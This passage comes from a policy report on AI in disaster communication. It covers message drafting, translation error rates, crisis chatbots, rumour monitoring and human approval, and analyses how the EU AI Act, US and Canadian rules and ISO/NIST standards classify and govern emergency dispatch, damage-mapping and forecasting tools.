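| Risk: difficulty of verifying content | 29% |
| Risk: relying too much on AI | 24% |
| Action: keeping a human in the loop | 26% |

These percentages show the experts' priorities, not their levels of support. Each expert chose a top three from 18 actions, so one who left out human review may still consider it essential. Nearly half of the panel rated their knowledge of AI as basic. The results can help an agency decide what to test, but they don't measure how often the tools fail.

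The experts were more doubtful about using AI to engage with communities. One argued that handing such human processes to machines would not build trust. Another replied, in effect, that AI can respond with empathy, which hurried health workers sometimes fail to do. Both can be right, because a language model can add a kind sentence to a rushed evacuation message, but residents at a public meeting want to talk to someone who can change the plan.

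### Drafting and translation

AI drafting saves the most time when no template fits, for example when a flood reaches a chemical store. For a common hazard, a template is just as fast and avoids the risk of a language model inventing details such as road names. If staff use a language model, ordinary software should copy the place, time and instruction from the incident record into the draft, and the duty officer should compare those three items with the record before reading the rest. The model can also shorten an approved message to fit a 90-character alert, but a person has to check that the shortened version still gives the same instruction.

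Translation has a different weakness, because the person approving the message often cannot read the translation. Suppose a translation has a 2% chance of a serious error, such as "stay" for "leave". An agency that sends 12 updates a day in five languages produces 60 translations, with a 70% chance that at least one contains a serious error. Translating the templates before the season removes most of this risk, because speakers of each language can review them without hurry and only names and times change during the flood.

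When no template covers a message, the agency has to weigh sending a machine translation immediately against waiting for a human reviewer. If a reviewer can answer in three minutes, the agency should usually wait. If no reviewer will be available for an hour and the water is rising, a translation that is 98% likely to be right is far better than none. The agency can send it with a note that a computer translated it, and ask a speaker of the language to check it as soon as possible.

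Human translations are also an imperfect standard. ITU cites research suggesting that the Spanish terms for US weather watches, warnings and advisories do not convey the same urgency as the English ones. Reviewers should therefore judge how urgent a translation sounds as well as whether each word is correct.

An agency can measure its translation system's error rate in an afternoon by having the system translate 60 past messages and asking two speakers of the target language to mark any change in the action, place, time or urgency. If they find no serious errors, the agency can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 5%. That may be acceptable for updates about shelters but is too high for evacuation orders. Dialects need separate tests, because when UNESCO collected feedback on its chatbot from 150 people in Rwanda, village-level dialects caused problems.

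### Chatbots

The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies Against Health Misinformation* describes chatbots as cheap, easy to scale and able to give validated answers to common questions. These are good reasons to use them in routine risk communication, where a resident who gets a poor answer about storing drinking water can wait for a correction.

In a crisis, the same error can also mislead many people. If 500 people in a warned area asked a chatbot without alert data whether they were safe, about 190 would be falsely reassured, based on the 38% rate in the severe-weather test described earlier.

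Instructions to the model did not solve this problem in the test, so separate software should handle official alerts. Before the model answers, this software should look up the alerts for the user's location and show the current one word for word. It should also block the model from judging whether a place is safe. If the connection to the alert data fails, the chatbot should stop answering questions about the hazard and direct people to the emergency number and local radio. Staff can test these safeguards every hour during an event by sending the chatbot 20 prepared questions from inside and outside the warned area.

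### Rumour monitoring

FEMA advises public information officers (PIOs) to check whether a report is plausible, timely and original, whether its source is trustworthy, and how it could affect the response. It adds that automated processes cannot replace human analysis. Language models have become much better at sorting posts since FEMA gave this advice in 2020. They still cannot tell from a post alone whether a bridge has collapsed, so somebody has to phone the crew or look at a camera.

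The sorting can itself produce a lot of work. Suppose people write 10,000 posts an hour, 20 of which report someone trapped. A model that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will pass on 18 real reports and about 100 false ones. Checking them at one minute each takes two people. The agency should plan for those people or raise the threshold, which will leave some real reports unread.

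An area with few social media posts may be the worst hit. ITU cites Kate Crawford's observation that the people who post most about a disaster are not those it affects most severely. Power cuts widen this gap by preventing people from posting. A map of posts can therefore help responders decide where to send help, but a lack of posts is never a reason to exclude an area.

### Which outputs need a person's release

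| AI output | Routine work | During a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| New public message | The communication manager approves it. | The commander or deputy approves it. |
| Approved template with the blanks filled in | A staff member checks it. | The duty officer checks the place, time and instruction. Alerts that leave only seconds go out automatically. |
| Translation | A speaker reviews it. | A speaker reviews new text, unless waiting would leave people in danger without a warning. |
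| Chatbot answer | Staff review a sample afterwards. | The chatbot shows official text automatically. A person answers anything else about safety. |
| Correction of a rumour | The communication manager approves it. | A person confirms the facts, then the lead PIO approves it. |
| Internal summary of posts | No approval needed. | No approval needed, but staff see it marked as unverified. |

*Smart Alerts for Complex Risks* (Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2025) describes three ways to divide the work between people and AI. AI can support a decision that people make, it can draft a message for people to approve, or people and AI can analyse the event in parallel and combine their results before anyone sends a message. Parallel analysis takes the most staff time, but suits a question such as whether a dam is failing, because the engineer forms a view before seeing the model's result. Jitkajornwanich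 and Kee offer these as a design framework and have not tested which works best.

### Telling the public that a forecast came from AI

Jitkajornwanich and Kee also propose matching the wording of public alerts to the model's confidence. This works only if the model is well calibrated and the agency states the likelihood separately from the instruction. Suppose a plan calls for evacuation at a 25% chance of flooding. If the message becomes milder as the probability falls, people will hear a vague warning at 30% and stay at home when they should leave.

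The Common Alerting Protocol, an international format for warnings that ITU recommends, already separates these things. It has one field for how soon people should act, another for how severe the event could be and a third for how certain it is. An event with a chance of more than about 50% counts as "likely", and one below that as "possible". An evacuation at 30% therefore carries the label "possible" together with an instruction to leave immediately, and the text has to explain why both are right. An invented example is:

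> If you are in the Oakford riverside area, leave now. There is about a 3 in 10 chance that the river will flood your street after 9 PM. If it does, the road out will close quickly. The shelter is at Oakford High School. The next update is at 7 PM.

The message does not mention AI because its readers have little time and the origin of the forecast would not change what they should do. The agency can put that information on the linked web page: "This forecast comes from a computer model that uses AI. A forecaster checked it at 5:40 PM. Of the last 20 times it gave a chance of about 3 in 10, the river flooded 7 times." The agency should include the second sentence only if a forecaster did check the forecast. But a chatbot or synthetic voice should identify itself at the start, because people may think they are talking to a person. The law may also require disclosure, depending on the country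 and the use.

In the second round of Mahl and colleagues' survey, 59% of the experts placed transparency among their three most important principles. They considered the loss of public trust through AI the most urgent danger to address. Disclosure alone will not prevent that loss if people first hear about the AI after it makes a mistake. Routine communication is the time to explain which forecasts use AI, how often they have been wrong and who checks them. After a false alarm, the agency can then add the case to a record that residents already know.

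## Checking the arrangements against laws and standards

The laws and standards below mainly determine which systems need formal testing, documentation and human oversight, so an agency with sensible error margins and handover rules can still break the law. An agency can also comply with all of them and still miss most emergencies, because none of them sets a numerical error margin for disaster tools. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules.

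### Emergency calls and dispatch under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and its point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency first response services, set priorities for dispatching them, or triage emergency patients. EENA, the association for Europe's emergency number, explains in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that the Act allows these systems if they meet specific requirements.

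The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply point 5(d) to a range of disaster tools. Consultation on the draft was due to end on 23 July 2026, before formal adoption, according to the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The examples below may therefore change in the final version.

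| Tool | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk | It classifies calls and sets priorities. |
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps to classify the call, even though a person decides. |
| Transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords | Not high-risk | It does not evaluate the call. |
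| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and clearly recommends where to send staff | High-risk | It helps to decide when or where to dispatch crews. |
| Interprets flood or wildfire risk so that a commander can position crews in advance | Exempt | It only prepares an assessment that people evaluate and confirm. |
| Forecasts potential disasters in general | Not high-risk | It has no link to dispatch. |

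Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve each output. Human involvement can only help show that an exemption applies, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment that people make. A system that profiles individuals does not qualify for these exemptions.

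In both wildfire examples in the table, the system uses risk data to help position crews and people make the decision. However, one system clearly recommends where staff should go, while the other only supplies information. An update that added a recommendation such as "send three engines to the north ridge" could move a product from the exempt group to the high-risk group, so an agency should check the classification whenever the outputs change.

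A smoke-detection camera is probably not high-risk if it only alerts a dispatcher. Under the control levels suggested earlier, the system would automatically send the nearest crew if nobody responded within two minutes. That rule would probably make the system high-risk, because its alert could then trigger a dispatch. The rule may still be worth having, but the agency should weigh the cost of compliance before adopting it.

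An agency that adds such a rule may take on the supplier's legal duties. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The original provider normally has to help with documentation and testing. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, still exempts providers that have clearly specified that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An agency should look for such a clause before it connects a forecast to its dispatch software.

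The draft guidelines do not discuss AI that answers non-emergency lines. Such a system still has to recognise real emergencies and transfer those callers, a task similar to the draft's high-risk example of software that looks for life-threatening cases in a queue of calls. An EU call centre should therefore assume that the system is high-risk unless it gets legal advice to the contrary.

### Damage maps and public aid

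The draft guidelines do not directly address whether point 5(d) covers damage maps. They suggest that first response services may include organisations that carry out search, rescue and evacuation. A map that determines which district search teams visit first therefore probably sets a dispatch priority under that point.

The closest exempt example is a display that shows a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures without evaluating this information for triage. A drone photograph with street names would fit that description. CLARKE's labels are harder to classify because the model grades each building's damage. If search teams visit the buildings marked "destroyed" first, the grades largely determine their route.

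A separate entry, point 5(a), covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate a person's eligibility for essential public assistance. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of draft examples, classifies a system that flags applications for further investigation as high-risk even though a case handler makes the decision, because a flag can delay or block payment. By the same reasoning, a damage map would probably be high-risk if officials used it to pick out doubtful claims for repair grants. The examples concern benefits such as unemployment support and social housing, so it is less certain that every kind of disaster aid counts.

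A map's classification can therefore change after the emergency. A city might use the map only as background information during the rescue, then give it to the housing department a month later. Each new use needs a new legal check and a new accuracy test.

### Critical infrastructure

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the draft guidelines, a member state must also have designated the operator as critical under a separate EU directive. The examples include software that links water levels to lock management for road traffic during floods, and software that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. A national flood forecast would not normally fall under this point.

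Under the draft, a safety component must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Suppose an EU city had a drinking-water dam like Seattle's above Carnation. Software that detected abnormal behaviour in the dam would probably qualify as a safety component, but software that sounded the siren might not, because the siren protects people downstream rather than the dam. Excluding the siren software would be odd, since people could drown if it failed.

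The July amendment supports a broader reading because it defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, which clearly covers a siren. The Commission published its draft in May, before Parliament and the Council adopted that definition, so an operator should not rely on the narrower test.

The draft is also unclear about maintenance. It lists detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function, but classifies predictive maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines as not high-risk where other safeguards work without them. An operator relying on those examples should record which independent safeguard would prevent harm if the AI failed.

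### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including emergency calls, dispatch and public aid |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as some medical devices |
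| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older systems otherwise have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Whether a system counts as older depends on when the first unit of its model went on sale or into service. A supplier that first sold a call-sorting tool to a public call centre in November 2027 could install the same version in another in 2029, and both would have until August 2030 to comply. A significant change in design would end that grace period. Retraining that changes how the tool ranks calls might count as one, so a buyer should ask for the date of the first sale and a list of changes since then.

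Some duties already apply. Agencies have to support their staff's AI literacy, although the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Providers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. The provider of a flood chatbot can therefore have transparency duties even if the chatbot is not high-risk.

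### Accuracy under Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans.

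The article does not specify a metric or a minimum score. Under Recital 74, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The recital also urges providers to avoid misleading statements. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, which may eventually make "appropriate" more precise.

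Until then, a supplier could declare a figure that is true but uninformative, such as CLARKE's score of 0.834 in the Florida exercise. For a call-sorting tool, the buyer should ask what share of life-threatening calls the tool identified, what share of its urgent labels were wrong, and how many calls each figure is based on. The buyer should also ask for separate results for each language and for poor phone lines.

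A supplier's accuracy declaration can comply with the law even if the tool is outside the centre's error margin. This would be the case if the supplier declares that the tool recognises 92% of life-threatening calls and the centre requires 95%. The centre should put the 95% requirement in the contract, together with the test that will check it and the centre's right to stop using the tool if it fails that test.

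### Whether Article 14 requires a person to approve each action

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

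According to SAPEA's review, Article 14 explicitly prohibits human-out-of-the-loop systems for high-risk uses, which rules out fully autonomous decisions even when time is critical. The article contains no such explicit ban. It requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That requirement would be largely unnecessary if Article 14 already required approval for every high-risk decision.

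SAPEA is right that nobody can leave a high-risk system running unattended. If a dispatch system sends crews all night while the control room is empty, nobody is overseeing it effectively. The same system can meet Article 14 if a trained dispatcher watches it and can recall a crew or stop the software, even without approving each departure. Courts and regulators have yet to settle how much supervision is enough.

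Very fast actions are harder to assess. If AI closes a gas valve two seconds after it detects an earthquake, nobody can review that decision in time. Under Article 14, oversight depends on the risks, the level of autonomy and the context, so it might be enough to monitor the system, be able to disable it and have a safe way to reopen the valve. A public earthquake alert is probably not high-risk under point 5(d), because it warns people without dispatching responders.

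The article does less to ensure that review works. It requires that reviewers can remain aware of automation bias, but not that anyone measure how many errors they catch. A training slide about automation bias may therefore satisfy an auditor even if reviewers miss most planted errors. Article 26 adds that the organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which rules out a duty officer without the power to refuse the system's recommendations.

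Aid decisions can also fall under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. SAPEA notes that Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The law allows exceptions, but requiring a person to approve every refusal of aid, as suggested earlier, is safer.

### Whether early warning tools are high-risk

SAPEA also reads Annex III as excluding general early warning, situational awareness and risk prediction tools unless they directly affect dispatch or involve public benefits. The Commission's draft supports this reading for forecasting. Under the draft, systems that alert responders to a need are covered only if they are specifically intended to decide when or where to dispatch those responders. SAPEA's reading mainly needs an exception for critical infrastructure, where a flood model that controls a safety function could be high-risk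 under point 2.

The review is inconsistent on this point. One example is a French company that analysed satellite and sensor data for German authorities during the 2021 floods, for early warning and damage assessment. SAPEA writes that the company would now have to comply with the high-risk requirements. Nothing in the example links the system to dispatch or public benefits, however, so the review's general rule is more convincing than this example.

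An agency also has to assess the whole chain of AI systems, because the draft guidelines treat several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision. If a flood forecast passes automatically to a second program that assigns rescue boats to villages, the combination is probably high-risk, but the weather service that publishes the same forecast for everyone has not built such a system.

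### What SAPEA found missing from crisis tools

The review compares the Act's requirements for high-risk systems with tools that agencies use or pilot in crises.

| Requirement | Gap that SAPEA reports |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Developers do not assess risks continuously or monitor tools after deployment. |
| Data quality | Training data are often incomplete, biased or poorly documented. |
| Transparency | Many models are difficult to audit. |
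| Human oversight | Agencies do not use human approval consistently or test it under stress. |
| Technical documentation | Documents are often informal or proprietary. |
| Conformity assessment | Most humanitarian and civil protection tools have not had one. |

The table lists no products or counts, so it cannot show how common each gap is. The gap in conformity assessment is unsurprising, because such assessment was not yet required when SAPEA published the review in December 2025. Some of the tools it mentions, such as language models that help write reports, may not be high-risk.

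The row on human oversight is the most useful for an agency, which can start testing its reviewers under stress before the duties apply.

SAPEA also explains that the Act applies to suppliers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, but exempts systems used for military, defence or national security purposes. An American damage-mapping company could therefore be covered. The exemption might apply to software used in a chemical attack handled under a national security mandate, but not in a chemical spill handled by civil protection. An agency that uses the same software for both should keep the same safeguards, because the model will make the same mistakes.

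### Federal and state rules in the United States

The main US federal rules apply to federal agencies' own use of AI. Under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services and dams is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight with a fail-safe. They had a year to comply, after which they must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements unless they have a waiver.

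Human involvement can affect a system's classification more in the US than in the EU. If FEMA refused aid mainly because a model labelled a house undamaged, the label would be a principal basis for the refusal. It probably would not be if an inspector visited every house and the label only helped to plan the visits. At the National Weather Service, a forecaster who compares an AI forecast with several other models may not be using it as a principal basis for a warning. But if offices come to rely on one AI model because it is usually the best, its use could become high-impact without any change to the software. Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, where outsiders can check how a system has been classified.

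The memorandum does not bind the state and local centres that answer most 911 calls. Some state laws on AI apply to them, but these tend not to cover accuracy. A Texas law in force since January 2026, for example, requires state and local government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI, but it sets no limit on how many emergencies a call-answering assistant may miss. A county therefore has to put its accuracy requirements in its contract with the supplier.

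### Canada's rule on final decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is stricter than Article 14 on one point. It sorts federal administrative decisions into four impact levels and requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest. A federal refusal of disaster aid could fall under this rule, but a flood forecast would not, because it is not a decision about a particular person. The directive does not cover provincial or municipal emergency call centres.

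### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) is the closest match to the handover rules described earlier. It covers how people can observe an automated AI system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, what the transfer requires, including time, and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer. If a dispatcher needs three minutes to understand a case but has to decide within two, the handover will come too late however well the dispatcher performs. The system should therefore hand over such cases earlier or prepare a safe default action. The specification helps an agency look for this problem, but each agency has to measure its own times.

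ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Organisations can be certified to the standard. A supplier's certificate is evidence that it manages AI in an orderly way, but doesn't show that its flood model detects floods, so a tender should also ask for test results.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It recommends that organisations define how people oversee a system and who can switch it off if it performs badly. It explicitly leaves risk tolerance to the organisation. A disaster agency can use the cost-loss rule and the one-page margin to set its tolerance.

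The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a focus group on AI for natural disaster management, which produced technical reports on data, modelling and communications. The work continues in a global initiative on AI and resilience to natural hazards. The work is more specific to disasters than the ISO and NIST documents, but it offers guidance and examples and does not set a common limit on errors.

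A single limit would not work well, because error tolerance depends on the action, as it did for the Red Cross managers in Uganda. A stronger criticism is that none of these rules and standards requires an agency to state, before buying a system, how many missed emergencies it would accept. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the results are good enough, even if the supplier declares the system's accuracy and a reviewer signs every form.

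### Compliance table for three systems

The table assumes that a public agency uses each system. The EU classifications follow the Commission's draft guidelines, so an agency should check them against the final version.

| | Flood forecast | Call-sorting tool | Damage map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Forecasters consult it before issuing warnings. | It suggests a priority for each emergency call. | It guides search teams and later supports aid decisions. |
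| EU classification | Normally not high-risk. This can change if it controls dispatch or a safety function in critical infrastructure. | High-risk under point 5(d), even if a dispatcher approves each priority. | Probably high-risk if it sets the order of searches or helps to decide eligibility for public aid. |
| EU accuracy rule | No duty under Article 15. | The supplier declares accuracy levels and metrics. | The same as for call sorting, if high-risk. |
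| EU oversight rule | No duty under Article 14. | A trained person can override and stop it. | The same, if high-risk. A person should also approve refusals of aid. |
| EU start date | No high-risk deadline. | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for older systems without significant design changes. | The same as for call sorting, if high-risk. |
| US federal rule | High-impact if a federal agency uses it as a principal basis for warnings. | Does not bind local 911 centres. | High-impact if a federal agency uses it as a principal basis for aid decisions. |
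| Most useful standard | NIST framework, for documenting risk tolerance | ISO/IEC TS 8200, for transfers to a dispatcher | NIST framework, for testing and monitoring |
| Margin the agency must set | Hit rate and false alarm ratio at each lead time | Share of life-threatening calls given too low a priority | Share of destroyed buildings missed, and wrong labels in aid cases |
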